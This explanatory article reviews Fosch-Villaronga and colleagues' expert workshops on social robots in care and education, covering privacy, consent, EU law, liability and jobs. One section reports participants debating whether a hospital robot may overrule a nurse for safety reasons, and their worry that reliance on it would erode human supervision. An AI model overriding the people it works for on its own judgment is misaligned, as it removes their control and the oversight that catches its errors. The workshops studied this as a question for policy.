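# Eduard Fosch-Villaronga's expert workshops on the ethical, legal and societal concerns of social robots

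## How the four workshops gathered expert opinion

Social robots interact with people through dialogue, gaze, gesture and displays of emotion. Paro, a robot seal from Japan, soothes people with dementia. Nao and Pepper, humanoid robots from SoftBank Robotics, are used in classrooms, clinics and shops. Such robots can record what happens in private rooms and take over part of a carer's job, but lawmakers had written few rules specifically for them when they reached the market. Between October 2015 and March 2017, the legal scholar Eduard Fosch-Villaronga and several colleagues held four workshops at robotics conferences, where 43 participants discussed what could go wrong with social robots in therapy, care and education, and what to do about it.

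The main account of these discussions is *Gathering Expert Opinions for Social Robots' Ethical, Legal, and Societal Concerns*, a workshop paper by Fosch-Villaronga, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2019). The *International Journal of Social Robotics* published it online in November 2019 and in print in May 2020. The researchers asked what experts perceive as the key ethical, legal and societal (ELS) challenges of social robots, and what recommendations could help to overcome them.

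Fosch-Villaronga was a doctoral student in law at Bologna and Barcelona when the workshops began, and he was working at Leiden University's centre for law and digital technologies when the paper appeared. Christoph Lutz, who trained in sociology and management, studies privacy and participation in digital media at BI Norwegian Business School in Oslo. Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux, of the University of Zurich, wrote a 2018 book on designing data protection into connected devices.

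The authors define social robots by the kind of contact they have with people. A social robot expresses and perceives emotions, converses, models the person in front of it and maintains a relationship over time, whereas a powered exoskeleton or robotic wheelchair interacts with its user physically. A social robot usually deals with one person at close range and has low to medium autonomy, so it still needs human help. Workshop participants also discussed exoskeletons, wheelchairs and drones, which fall well outside this definition, and some of the concerns in the paper come from those discussions.

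### The workshop series

The first workshop took place at New Friends 2015, the first international conference on social robots in therapy and education, held in Almere, the Netherlands, on 22 and 23 October. Fosch-Villaronga organised it with two roboticists, Jordi Albo-Canals and Mohamed Bouri. The three invited judges, philosophers, engineers, care professionals and anthropologists, among others, in *Igniting a debate on legal, therapeutic and educational robotics* (2015), a notice on the robotics news site Robohub. They wanted the disciplines to notice that they shared problems. One of their examples was privacy, which is vital to lawyers and may look irrelevant to roboticists, although researchers in human–robot interaction study a version of it when they ask how far a robot may intrude on someone's personal space.

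*Conference Proceedings New Friends 2015* (Heerink and de Jong, 2015) contains eleven short workshop papers under legal, ethical, social and practical headings, on subjects such as assistive technology for dementia, robot therapy for autism and exoskeletons in daily life. They almost certainly come from the Almere workshop, since all three of its organisers are among the contributors. Yet Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues write that the conferences offered no official outlet and that the participants' papers therefore did not appear as workshop proceedings. That may be true of the later meetings, but readers can still consult what the Almere participants wrote before anyone summarised it.

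Twin workshops followed in November 2016. The organisers held one in Barcelona on 2 November, at the second New Friends conference, and the other in Yokohama on 14 November, at the annual symposia of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. By then, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux had joined the organising team.

The last workshop took place in Edinburgh on 24 March 2017, at the European Robotics Forum, the yearly meeting of Europe's robotics researchers and companies. According to the forum's programme, euRobotics' *Workshop Digest* (2017), it consisted of two ninety-minute sessions on healthcare robotics, with abstracts invited on rehabilitation, surgery and homecare. Surgical robots are not social robots in the authors' sense, so the Edinburgh discussion had a wider scope than the paper's title suggests.

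### Recruitment and format

The organisers recruited through open calls to robot engineers, legal practitioners, psychologists, ethicists, philosophers and cognitive scientists. They circulated the calls through social media, their own universities, and mailing lists for roboticists and for communication and internet researchers. Lutz's earlier summary of the project, *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues of Social Robots*, also lists word of mouth. For Barcelona, Lutz's *Call for Abstracts* (2016) gave applicants from 28 June to 15 July to submit one or two pages. People could also register without presenting.

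The organisers chose participants from the submissions based on each abstract's relevance and contribution to the field. Co-authors were welcome, but usually only one author per abstract came, and the organisers counted only that person. The total of 43 includes the three moderators. Apart from the organisers, all but one participant attended a single workshop, so each meeting had roughly ten newcomers. They came from various disciplines and, according to *The key challenges of social robots* (Lutz, 2019), more than ten countries. Most of their papers dealt with healthcare, and "care" was the largest single topic, at 21% of the total.

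This procedure favoured people who already worked on robots or robot law and went to robotics conferences. Older people living with care robots, and their families, were unlikely to see the call. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues themselves noted that the participants' favourable view of robots in healthcare could be biased, because everyone in the room worked in a related field.

The format varied. According to the authors, participants in Almere and Edinburgh each presented an abstract and named the challenges they found most pressing. A moderator then led an open discussion of recommendations while the organisers took notes. Matthias Scheutz, a keynote speaker at the conference, moderated in Almere, and Sanja Dogramadzi of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory moderated in Edinburgh. The Edinburgh programme in the euRobotics digest looks more elaborate, with five keynote speakers and three round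 tables, each with its own moderators. Participants there could attend without an abstract, though the organisers asked them to read a booklet beforehand.

The two 2016 workshops were more structured. Each lasted four hours, with a half-hour break. Participants received a booklet in advance with definitions, figures on healthcare robots, ethical guidelines and relevant law, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a draft European Parliament resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The booklet also contained everyone's extended abstracts and three case studies about an assistive robot for older adults, a robot for cognitive therapy and a flying robot for care. The case studies mixed real and invented details.

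Each participant explained their abstract and connected it with one of the cases. The others responded from their own expertise, and everyone, including the organisers, wrote ideas on sticky notes and sorted them into categories. The three organisers moderated, asking questions and challenging what people said. Participants discussed problems before the break and recommendations after it, and the organisers encouraged them to recall how society had dealt with similar problems in older technologies. The organisers also made audio recordings and, with the participants' consent, put them on the workshop website.

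### From sticky notes to five themes

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues analysed the workshops using what they call a discursive summary. They went through the recordings, their own notes and photographs of the sticky notes, and discussed among themselves how to arrange the contents. They then wrote a report and drew five themes from it: privacy and security, legal uncertainty, autonomy and agency, employment, and the replacement of human interaction. They chose not to transcribe and code the discussions, as qualitative researchers usually do. Coding involves labelling each passage by topic and grouping the labels, which lets researchers trace any finding back to the words that support it. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues mention grounded theory, which builds its categories from the material, as an example of this approach.

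The authors caution that, without systematic transcription and analysis, their paper should not be read as an in-depth qualitative study. They call it a position paper, which presents their own views alongside those of the participants. To keep the two apart, they divide each theme into three parts. The challenges and recommendations are meant to reflect the participants' views, and a discussion adds the authors' reading of the literature. The separation is incomplete, however. The participants' recommendations on privacy, for instance, include a proposal to avoid cameras where another sensor would work, which the authors attribute to one of the organisers, who had raised it at several workshops.

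The evidence is also uneven, because the authors had recordings from Barcelona and Yokohama but only notes from Almere and Edinburgh. Nobody coded the material, so the paper contains no counts and uses phrases such as "one participant", "some participants" or "the participants agreed".

The workshop paper may overstate how far the participants agreed. It reports that all the participants in Barcelona and Yokohama agreed on a ban on military robots. But the same three authors had written that "the majority" agreed in Robohub's *A report on the ELS Workshop 2016*, published on 6 January 2017, less than eight weeks after the Yokohama meeting. The two statements cannot both be right about Yokohama. The earlier one is more believable, because they wrote it while their memory was fresh and because people summarizing a discussion are more likely to turn a majority into a consensus than the reverse.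 The recordings might settle the question. Little else in the paper depends on the answer, since military robots lie outside therapy and education, but the other statements about what "the participants" thought rest on the same procedure.

The workshop paper omits some contributions that the organisers noted in the Robohub report. One was a question about whether informed consent should cover a person's data after death. Another was a suggestion that randomly chosen citizens, like a jury, should advise on policy and robot design. The paper mentions religion only in its summary table and in passing, without reporting what participants said about it. According to the 2017 report, they had remarked that people of different religions differ in how readily they see agency or spirit in an object.

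### Topics the organisers set

Participants worked from topics the organisers had chosen. In the call for Barcelona, Lutz and the other organisers named dignity, privacy and liability as the overarching issues, and required every contribution to touch on one of four topics: the changing environment of healthcare and education, dignity and ethics, privacy, or liability. The Yokohama workshop took up dignity, privacy and liability in that order. The booklet's case studies dealt with privacy and responsibility, among other issues, as did its legal readings. Because participants at these two meetings were steered towards these topics, their discussion of privacy and of who is responsible for a robot's mistakes is weak evidence that they would have put those problems first on their own.

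The theme of lost human contact arose in a similar way. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues report that the organisers told the audience at every workshop about the European Parliament's worry that care robots might reduce contact between people. The participants were therefore reacting to a concern the organisers had raised, and some of them doubted it.

Still, the agenda did not fully determine the themes. Dignity had the most prominent place in the call but did not become one of the five themes, and the authors mention it mainly when discussing the literature on isolation in care. Employment became a theme even though nobody had listed it as a separate topic. Lutz also recalls that some themes arose outside the three case studies, and concludes that organisers should keep such discussions open. It is less clear why dignity did not become a theme. Participants may have found the word too vague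 to work with, or they may have discussed it at length and the authors then filed the remarks under human contact. An early label for that theme, "dehumanizing practice", makes the second explanation quite plausible, but without transcripts it remains a guess.

### How far the method carries

This kind of discussion is good for identifying problems and attempted remedies, because one informed participant is enough to establish that they exist, whether or not that person is typical. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues' best example is the Tokku zone, a Japanese special zone where developers test robots in real settings and the results inform regulation. They say they would have overlooked such arrangements if the experts had not pointed them out. A survey with fixed questions would probably have missed them too, because its designers would not have known to ask about them.

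Measuring how widespread a view is would require a different design, because the 43 participants were not a sample of any definable group. Even a careful count of their opinions would describe only the people who came. Comparing the Yokohama and Barcelona workshops would not show how Japanese and European attitudes differ, because both groups were small and they met at different kinds of conference. The authors rule out such comparisons because the workshops were exploratory and held in different settings, with too few people per field to compare disciplines, research cultures or career stages.

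They name two further limits. Covering many issues left little time for each, and new concerns will keep turning up because the field moves quickly. They still defend choosing breadth over depth. They argue that most of the literature examines one challenge from the angle of one discipline, and they wanted an overview that a newcomer could use as a "one-stop-shop". The openness also brought them insights they had not expected. Lutz similarly defends using several venues, which he thinks brought in a plurality of voices and research cultures, and he singles out Yokohama as especially fruitful. These arguments are fair as long as the paper serves as a list of issues and proposals. The paper's closing paragraph goes a little too far in describing the overview as "in-depth", a few lines after explaining the choice of breadth over depth.

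They recommend that researchers who want comparisons use focus groups and sample participants by background. Those researchers could then compare scholars with practitioners, experts with laypeople, or users of cognitive therapy robots with users of physiotherapy robots.

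## What the experts said about privacy, security and the law

### Privacy and hacking

Privacy came up mostly in Almere and Barcelona, where participants tried to agree on a definition of it but could not. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues report that the participants then discussed how robots move around, monitor their surroundings, record their dealings with people and register daily routines. A wall camera covers only the room where it is installed, but a robot can enter private rooms and follow someone from place to place on its own, which struck the participants as new.

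In their own discussion, the authors distinguish physical from informational privacy. Physical privacy means having a space where nobody watches or interferes. A robot that enters an occupied bathroom intrudes on it even if the robot stores no data. Informational privacy means controlling what others learn about you. Social robots make this difficult because they constantly process data in the background and their lifelike manner makes it harder to understand what happens to that data. People can also invade each other's privacy through a robot, for instance by hacking it or spying through a telepresence robot, a mobile robot used for video calls.

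Participants worried about data that robots collect without the user noticing, giving the example of an exoskeleton that registers changes in the wearer's muscles. They asked whether such data belonged to the wearer, and whether the wearer could correct it or refuse to let the robot process it. The same questions apply to a social robot that reads faces and voices, since people often do not know what their expressions reveal.

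Participants in Yokohama described the most concrete problem, which arose in group therapy with children. Some parents had let the researchers use their child's images and data, and others had not. A robot's camera records the whole group, so one family's refusal affects the recording of everybody. A therapist could leave some children out or switch off the recording, but then those children would miss the therapy or the researchers would lose data. The workshop paper reports no remedy, and the consent procedures that participants proposed elsewhere would not help much, because they deal with one person at a time.

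Participants in Almere, Barcelona and Edinburgh feared that outsiders could take control of a therapy robot, as had already happened with other internet-connected devices. In Yokohama, according to Robohub, they discussed a data leak in South Korea and how elderly and disabled users are particularly exposed. They made few recommendations on security. EU lawmakers have since written more specific rules. The Machinery Regulation, a 2023 machine safety law, contains a new requirement on protection against alteration, which the Italian trade magazine Mondo Macchina equates with cybersecurity in *Agricultural machinery the novelties of EU regulation*. It will apply from January 2027.

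### Data protection law and consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the main EU law on personal data. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that its drafters were thinking of websites, cookies, profiling and automated decisions, and hardly at all of robots. They still expect it to shape what robots do, because whoever controls the data must tell people about the processing beforehand, let users see their data and have it erased on request, and build data protection into the system through organisational measures and technical ones such as encryption. They also want the maker's "privacy culture" to cover the robot from creation to deployment.

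One participant in Barcelona thought that the others were overdramatising the issue. She described three attitudes that users can take:

1. They let robots and manufacturers collect data without any control.
2. They say which data a robot may collect, and require it to anonymise the data immediately.
3. They forbid all collection.

She argued that if companies were open about what they did, users would choose the first, and the threat to privacy would disappear because they had agreed. But she expected the second to prevail. She thought the third gave the impression that all data collection should always be banned.

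Her preferred forecast would be hard to put into practice, because a social robot has to recognise its user from one day to the next and cannot do that with fully anonymous data. Her argument for the first attitude also depends on users understanding what they agree to. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, dispute that users can. They argue that informed consent requires people to absorb information and then decide freely, and that social robots interfere with both. They cite a robot that got people to disclose intimate details by first telling them its own "secrets", and Boxie, an MIT robot that obtained personal information because people found it adorable.

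Berzuk and colleagues apply the argument to an earlier study in which a Nao robot spent about fifteen minutes with an autistic boy. A child in such a session may tell the robot things he would not tell an adult, without understanding that it can record them. His parents may have to accept the supplier's terms or go without the therapy. The researchers ran no experiment of their own, and they concede that some of the most striking demonstrations of robot persuasion were staged. Their point about the parents is still hard to answer, because it does not depend on robots having any special power to persuade.

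Participants in Barcelona and Yokohama discussed dynamic consent as a remedy. A robot or its operator would ask for permission more often, and would ask again whenever the purpose changed. For example, a care home that bought a robot to remind residents to take their medicine would need new consent to use the recordings to train software. This is close to what the GDPR already requires of operators who rely on consent, which covers only specified purposes and can be withdrawn at any time. The proposal goes further because the GDPR sets no timetable for renewing consent. Asking more often would help people who have changed their minds, but it would do less for someone with dementia. If Berzuk and colleagues are right, it is also a poor idea to have a friendly robot ask for consent.

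Some participants also wanted companies to write data minimisation (collecting only the data they need) into their terms, and to process data only for the robot's primary purpose. Both principles are in the GDPR, which EU lawmakers had adopted in April 2016, before the Barcelona and Yokohama meetings. The organisers had included it in the booklet, so participants were partly endorsing a law they had just read.

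### Sensors and recording signals

The organiser who proposed avoiding cameras said that a drone could navigate without one and that a floor sensor could detect a patient's fall from vibrations. The sensor would call for help without taking a picture of a patient who might be half-dressed. It would be less intrusive than a camera but would still reveal when someone was up and moving around. The GDPR's requirement of data protection by design supports this approach but doesn't prescribe a particular sensor.

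In Yokohama, participants suggested that robots could make a sound when they record, like the shutter noise of phone cameras in South Korea. They acknowledged that phone users can install apps that take silent pictures. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues reply that the idea might work better on robots without an app store, and call for research. But a photograph takes an instant, while a social robot may record all day, so a light that stays on, or a sound when recording starts and stops, would suit a robot better.

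Berzuk and colleagues' argument makes the case for this modest proposal stronger than it is in the workshop paper. They point out that a robot can close its eyes while still filming through a camera elsewhere on its body. They advise designers to bring a robot's appearance closer to its real capabilities, and a reliable recording signal would do that. EU law does not require such a signal. The AI Act separately requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, lists this duty among those that lawmakers did not postpone. However, the duty does not specify how a robot should signal that it is recording.

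### Which law applies to a social robot

Participants repeatedly asked which law governed robots while lawmakers were still debating new rules. They listed EU rules on general product safety, defective products, medical devices, low-voltage equipment, electromagnetic compatibility and radio equipment. Which rules applied depended on the type of robot and where people used it. In Yokohama, participants mentioned the Henn-na Hotel, a Japanese hotel staffed largely by robots, as a sign that the industry had moved ahead of the law. Policymakers had concentrated on ethical guidelines, but participants generally wanted something more concrete and enforceable.

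The experts also found it hard to define a robot in law. The paper cites several definitions. The international standard ISO 8373 requires a mechanism programmable in two or more axes, with a degree of autonomy, that moves within its environment. An EU expert group preferred "AI in action in the physical world". The choice of definition affects borderline cases. A talking companion that only turns its head from side to side would fail the ISO test, and a robot that plays fixed scripts might fail the expert group's. The European Parliament said in its resolution on robotics that a definition was important but did not provide one, and the European Commission doubted that the law needed one. The EU has largely followed the Commission's view. It now regulates "AI systems" and "machinery", and a robot can be both.

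There is still uncertainty about individual products. In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) found that makers of healthcare robots often moved between medical device law and a non-medical ISO standard for personal care robots. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch also criticised the first draft of the AI Act because its list of high-risk uses included none in healthcare.

That criticism covers only part of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act places its heaviest general duties on high-risk systems, including requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk either because its use is on the Act's list or because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under other EU law. A therapy robot could qualify by the second route if it is a medical device that needs such an assessment.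 A companion robot sold without medical claims probably would not. However, emotion recognition is on the list, and many social robots attempt it. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, which limits what a classroom robot may do.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this scheme before most of the high-risk duties had begun. It came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software intended only for user assistance or convenience. A product that needs outside assessment only because of its radio equipment also no longer counts as high-risk for that reason. Both changes make the high-risk rules less likely to apply to the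 conversational software of an ordinary companion robot.

They also took machinery largely out of the AI Act's direct reach. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. For a robot that counts as machinery, the rules on AI will therefore sit mostly in machinery law, though a listed use such as emotion recognition can still bring it under the AI Act directly. The participants' patchwork has survived, with some larger patches. These are the main dates:

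| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Every EU country must have an AI regulatory sandbox in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for regulated products, such as medical devices; AI requirements for machinery must apply |
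| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, including older ones |

A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. However, robots intended for public authorities have only until 2030 to comply.

In Yokohama, participants from different continents thought that cultural differences might hinder global guidelines, although they all considered such guidelines a useful step towards legal certainty. They recommended that makers learn the laws and habits of each country where they introduce a robot. One participant in Barcelona did not believe that existing law could protect children's civil rights against robots and proposed using trade agreements such as the Trans-Pacific Partnership, from which the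 United States withdrew less than three months later, in January 2017.

### Regulation-by-design and testing zones

An Almere participant introduced regulation-by-design, which combines technical and organisational measures. Engineers would build legal limits into the robot, and the company would organise its work so that its products comply by default. For example, a robot could switch off its camera in bathrooms, while staff check every software update against the law. The technical measures work best for rules that a machine can apply without judgement, such as deleting a recording after thirty days. It is much harder to program a robot to decide whether an intrusion was reasonable. Current EU law relies heavily on organisational measures. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to run risk and quality management systems, and the GDPR requires organisational measures alongside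 technical ones.

Japanese participants proposed the Tokku zones as a model because they link testing with lawmaking, and the Yokohama group wanted them worldwide. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues noted that the European Parliament had also called for testing zones, but that Europe had no formal channel between robot development and regulation.

The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes partly fill that gap. In a sandbox, a developer and a public authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time before it goes on sale. The plan can include supervised tests in real-world conditions, and data protection authorities take part if the system processes personal data. Evidence-based regulatory learning is one of the sandboxes' aims under the Act. Still, a sandbox mainly helps a particular developer comply with existing rules, whereas the participants valued Tokku zones as a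 way to make better rules. The Omnibus postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year, to August 2027.

The European Parliament and Council now allow member states to permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, which can include robots, outside the sandboxes. A country must first adopt a framework with safeguards and notify the Commission. Countries are not required to permit these tests, so a robot maker may be able to test in only some of them. There is no evidence that the workshops led to the sandboxes, and the idea had other supporters in Europe, including the Parliament, which had called for testing zones.

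### A robot agency and certification

Participants also wanted a public agency for robots, which they said Japan already had. The agency could develop standards and codes of conduct for engineers, and certification bodies under it could test whether robots complied with the law. An international expert committee would do research and draft reports.

The EU has no such agency. Its closest equivalent is the AI Office within the European Commission, which covers AI in general. Under the Omnibus, the Office alone supervises many AI systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, if the same company or group developed both the system and the model. It can inspect companies and fine them. A robot maker that trained its own language model might therefore answer to the AI Office, while one that licensed a model from another company would answer to national authorities. Some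 products that already have specialist supervisors are exceptions. This division depends on who developed the software, which has little to do with the risks of putting a robot in a nursing home.

Certification has advanced further, but it leaves open the question that participants in Barcelona found most interesting. In one case study, they considered what should happen if a robot and a competent nurse disagreed about a patient. This led them to ask whether a robot could become a certified nurse or doctor, assuming it might know equally well what was best for the patient. They thought this would upset the hierarchy of hospitals, where the doctor usually decides.

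In EU certification, an assessment body checks whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale. The Omnibus sets out codes for the kinds of AI that each body is competent to assess, including emotion recognition and systems that learn from their environment. This comes fairly close to the certification bodies that participants imagined. However, a certificate gives a robot no professional standing, and whether a hospital should follow the robot's advice over a nurse's depends on medical law and the hospital's own rules.

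### Standards for robots that learn

At the time of the workshops, most robot standards dealt with physical contact, such as the risk of a robot arm hitting someone. Industry had begun to address ethics too, with BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots published in 2016, and *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE. Participants in Barcelona doubted that standards could cover ethical and social questions, because machine learning makes every robot different. The Yokohama group had similar but broader doubts, because robots differ in intelligence and capability and work in different settings. They wanted rules flexible enough for each case.

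Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues agree that robots that learn are harder to assess, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration had raised the same problem. They argue that medical device rules were not made for products that keep adapting. This objection is strong against any standard that tries to list what a robot will do, but weaker against standards for how a maker should test and monitor it. It does not apply to a robot whose software stops learning before it leaves the factory.

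EU lawmakers have mostly responded with procedural rules. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. CEMA, which represents manufacturers of farm machinery, adds in *The new Machinery Regulation is published* that makers of self-evolving machines must consider later behaviour in their risk assessment. This rule is not limited to farm machinery. The AI Act lets makers specify in advance how a high-risk system may change as it learns, and changes within those limits do not require a new assessment. This works only if the maker can predict the limits, which is easier for a robot that adjusts its speaking volume than for one that develops a personality with its owner.

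The European Parliament and Council gave delays in preparing the standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. They did not say that learning systems had proved impossible to standardise. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machine makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to take the state of science and technology into account.

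## What the experts said about responsibility, jobs and human contact

### When a robot and a nurse disagree

The Barcelona case, in which a robot and a nurse disagree, concerned authority as well as certification. Lutz later turned it into the question of whether a hospital robot may override a nurse's incorrect decision. His version is much easier because it assumes that somebody already knows the nurse is wrong. In a harder case, a robot might recommend keeping an old man in bed because its sensors detected an unsteady gait, while the nurse wants him to walk because he is losing strength. Both options have good reasons behind them, and nobody will know which advice was better until he falls or recovers.

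Participants asked whether robots should be able to overrule people for safety reasons, since a robot might understand the problem better. They feared that people would come to depend on such a robot and find it very hard to stop. This dependence would also weaken the most obvious safeguard, human supervision. A nurse who has seen the robot give good advice for a year has little reason to check it and gets less practice judging such cases herself. In *“I’ll take care of you,” said the robot*, Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals (2019) describe a similar danger for doctors, whose skills may decline as machine learning improves diagnoses.

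The participants wanted hospitals to settle the order of decisions in advance. They suggested either a hierarchy, in which the doctor's decision outranks the nurse's but not the patient's, or a procedure in which the user shares in the decision. The hierarchy would help the old man if he can decide for himself, because he could then get up. If he can't, it helps less, because the participants included the robot in both arrangements without giving it a rank. Some also mentioned dispute resolution like Wikipedia's, though they had little idea how to build it, and disputes on Wikipedia can last for weeks, which is usually too long for a hospital ward.

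They also discussed whom to blame when something goes wrong. Some insisted that people always design, program and maintain a robot, so what matters is establishing who set its controls and how. Others replied that this becomes harder when users help to design the robot. The Yokohama group spoke of "the 50 shades of autonomy", which included robots that decide on their own and robots that adapt to their user's will. Blame is harder to assign for an adaptive robot because the user has partly shaped it. The group also worried that such a robot would never challenge its user's decisions. According to the organisers' report on Robohub, a recurring issue was that all parties want to avoid responsibility for harm.

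### Whether a robot can be responsible

Participants in Yokohama disagreed about moral responsibility. One argued that people expect moral behaviour from beings they see as having a high degree of agency, roughly the capacity to act on one's own intentions. On this view, people expect it of adult humans but not of animals, and will hold a robot morally responsible only if they see it as an agent. Others added that gaze, speech and a human-like appearance affect how much agency people see in a robot, and that people set higher moral standards for machines than for humans. Another objected that it was unclear whether robots would have agency and, if so, whether it would resemble that of an animal, a corporation or an electronic agent.

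People may plausibly assign blame this way, but that does not mean they should. If the participants were right about appearances, a company could shift blame to its robot by giving it eyes and a pleasant voice.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues take a firmer position in their own discussion, arguing that designers should not escape responsibility because a robot behaves differently from what they intended. Their example is the robot dinosaur Pleo, which develops differently depending on how its owner treats it and on internal settings that make it disobey some of its rules. Its designers included these settings because an imperfect personality keeps people interested for longer, so they can hardly call the disobedience unexpected. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues add that such robots are difficult to certify and unsuitable for some autism therapies, which rely on predictable behaviour.

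In 2017, the European Parliament suggested "electronic personality" for robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with others, so that the robot itself could owe compensation. Critics objected in an open letter asking the European Commission to concentrate on human health and safety. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues do not take a clear side. They note that the law already gives rights and duties to corporations, and that inheritance law can recognize even a person not yet conceived. But a robot, unlike a corporation with its assets and directors, has only what somebody gives it, so a victim would still depend on the owner or maker for compensation. Participants in Yokohama said that anyone who discusses rights for robots should also decide on their obligations.

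The Parliament itself abandoned the idea. In October 2020, it proposed liability rules based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's later laws on AI and product liability place duties on companies and people.

### Who pays for the damage

Participants were confident that the general remedy was to divide responsibility clearly among developers, manufacturers, the institutions that adopt robots, maintenance firms and users. Users would bear more responsibility if the robot adapted to them. Participants also wanted to prevent accidents through protocols like those for aircraft, and through separate lanes for autonomous vehicles, which could also help driverless ambulances and robotic wheelchairs.

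They made several proposals for compensating victims:

- A compensation fund, like those for natural disasters, would pay for harm that was no human's fault. This would spare victims a long search for someone to sue, but makers would have less reason to be careful if others paid into the fund.
- Insurance could work as it does for cars. Participants could not decide whether every robot needed it. The authors add that insurers would struggle to price a robot that keeps learning, and that robots differ too much for one scheme.
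- A matrix, which one participant took from the legal scholar Melinda Lohmann's work on self-driving vehicles, would determine liability from the robot's autonomy and the complexity of its surroundings. A robot that plays fixed scripts in a quiet therapy room would be at one end, and a robot that moves around a busy ward by itself at the other. The workshop paper does not explain who would be liable in each case.

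The workshop paper and the earlier Robohub report give different versions of another proposal. In the paper, participants compare robots with objects and body parts that insurers assign values to, and ask whether a robotic prosthesis should count as a body part. In the Robohub report, the proposal is to assign different values to people so that a robot in an accident could choose "the best target". Both mention the risk of discrimination, which is much more serious in the Robohub version.

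EU law has since moved towards Fosch-Villaronga and his colleagues' view of unexpected behaviour. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Under both, victims must show that a defect caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless. The new directive treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn after sale. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which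 matters for robots that mainly talk. One Barcelona participant had complained that the law neglected the psychological and social consequences of damage caused by robots.

The directive would still not settle the hospital case. If the robot's advice was reasonable given what its sensors registered, the robot may not be defective even though the patient was harmed. Anyone claiming that the hospital relied on the robot too much, or ignored it, would have to prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against hospitals and care homes therefore depend on each country's rules. The EU has not set up a compensation fund for robots or made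 insurance compulsory for social robots.

### Relief for carers

A researcher working on robotic wheelchairs presented the hopeful view of how robots could affect employment. Some robots could motivate older people to train, be sociable and do things by themselves, which would reduce their carers' workload and leave more time for other activities.

Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 248 publications for *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* and found the same hope, along with warnings that carers may end up supervising and cleaning machines. They also saw a contradiction in expecting social robots to give carers more time to talk with residents, as many writers do, when these robots are built to take over or support that kind of interaction. Much of the promised relief comes from tasks such as lifting and carrying, which simpler machines could do. This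 objection doesn't apply to the wheelchair researcher's argument, but only because a wheelchair is not a social robot.

The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, used regional differences in robot subsidies to estimate how robots affected staffing in Japanese nursing homes. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, which the economists considered consistent with a lighter burden. This is better evidence than the studies of American and German industrial robots cited in the workshop paper, but it includes lifting and monitoring equipment and offers little evidence about robots that provide company.

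### The fear for talking therapies

Another participant feared that interactive agents would replace narrative therapists, who help patients rework the stories they tell about themselves. Narcissistic patients might welcome the change, because they could talk about themselves at length while leaving out their real problems. The agent would support their distorted interpretation without helping them. The danger is greatest with an agent that adapts to its user, for the reason the Yokohama group gave when discussing autonomy.

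Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite a forecast by the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne that computers were unlikely to take over work requiring social intelligence within a decade or two. They add that growing interest in emotion and empathy in robots might change this, though research on recognising emotions was not yet good enough. Language models have since made computers much better at conversation, so the forecast is less reassuring for therapists than it was in 2019.

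### Robots instead of immigrants

In Yokohama, Japanese participants said that older people in Japan did not want care from people who could not speak proper Japanese, and that robots could help with the severe shortage of care workers. They put this gently, but agreed that it gave the impression that robots were serving a soft, deeply rooted racism. The Robohub report states more bluntly that older people prefer Japanese carers or robots to immigrants. Neither account cites a survey. The exchange also mixed two motives. A resident may reasonably want a carer who understands her, and employers can meet that wish with language lessons, but lessons won't help if she rejects carers because of their origin.

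According to the earlier report, low wages made Japan's shortage of carers worse, and participants suggested higher pay and shorter hours. The workshop paper's recommendations on employment leave out this suggestion, although it addresses the shortage most directly. The paper's summary table also changes the point of the exchange to a warning that robots replacing low-skilled workers could strengthen anti-immigration sentiment.

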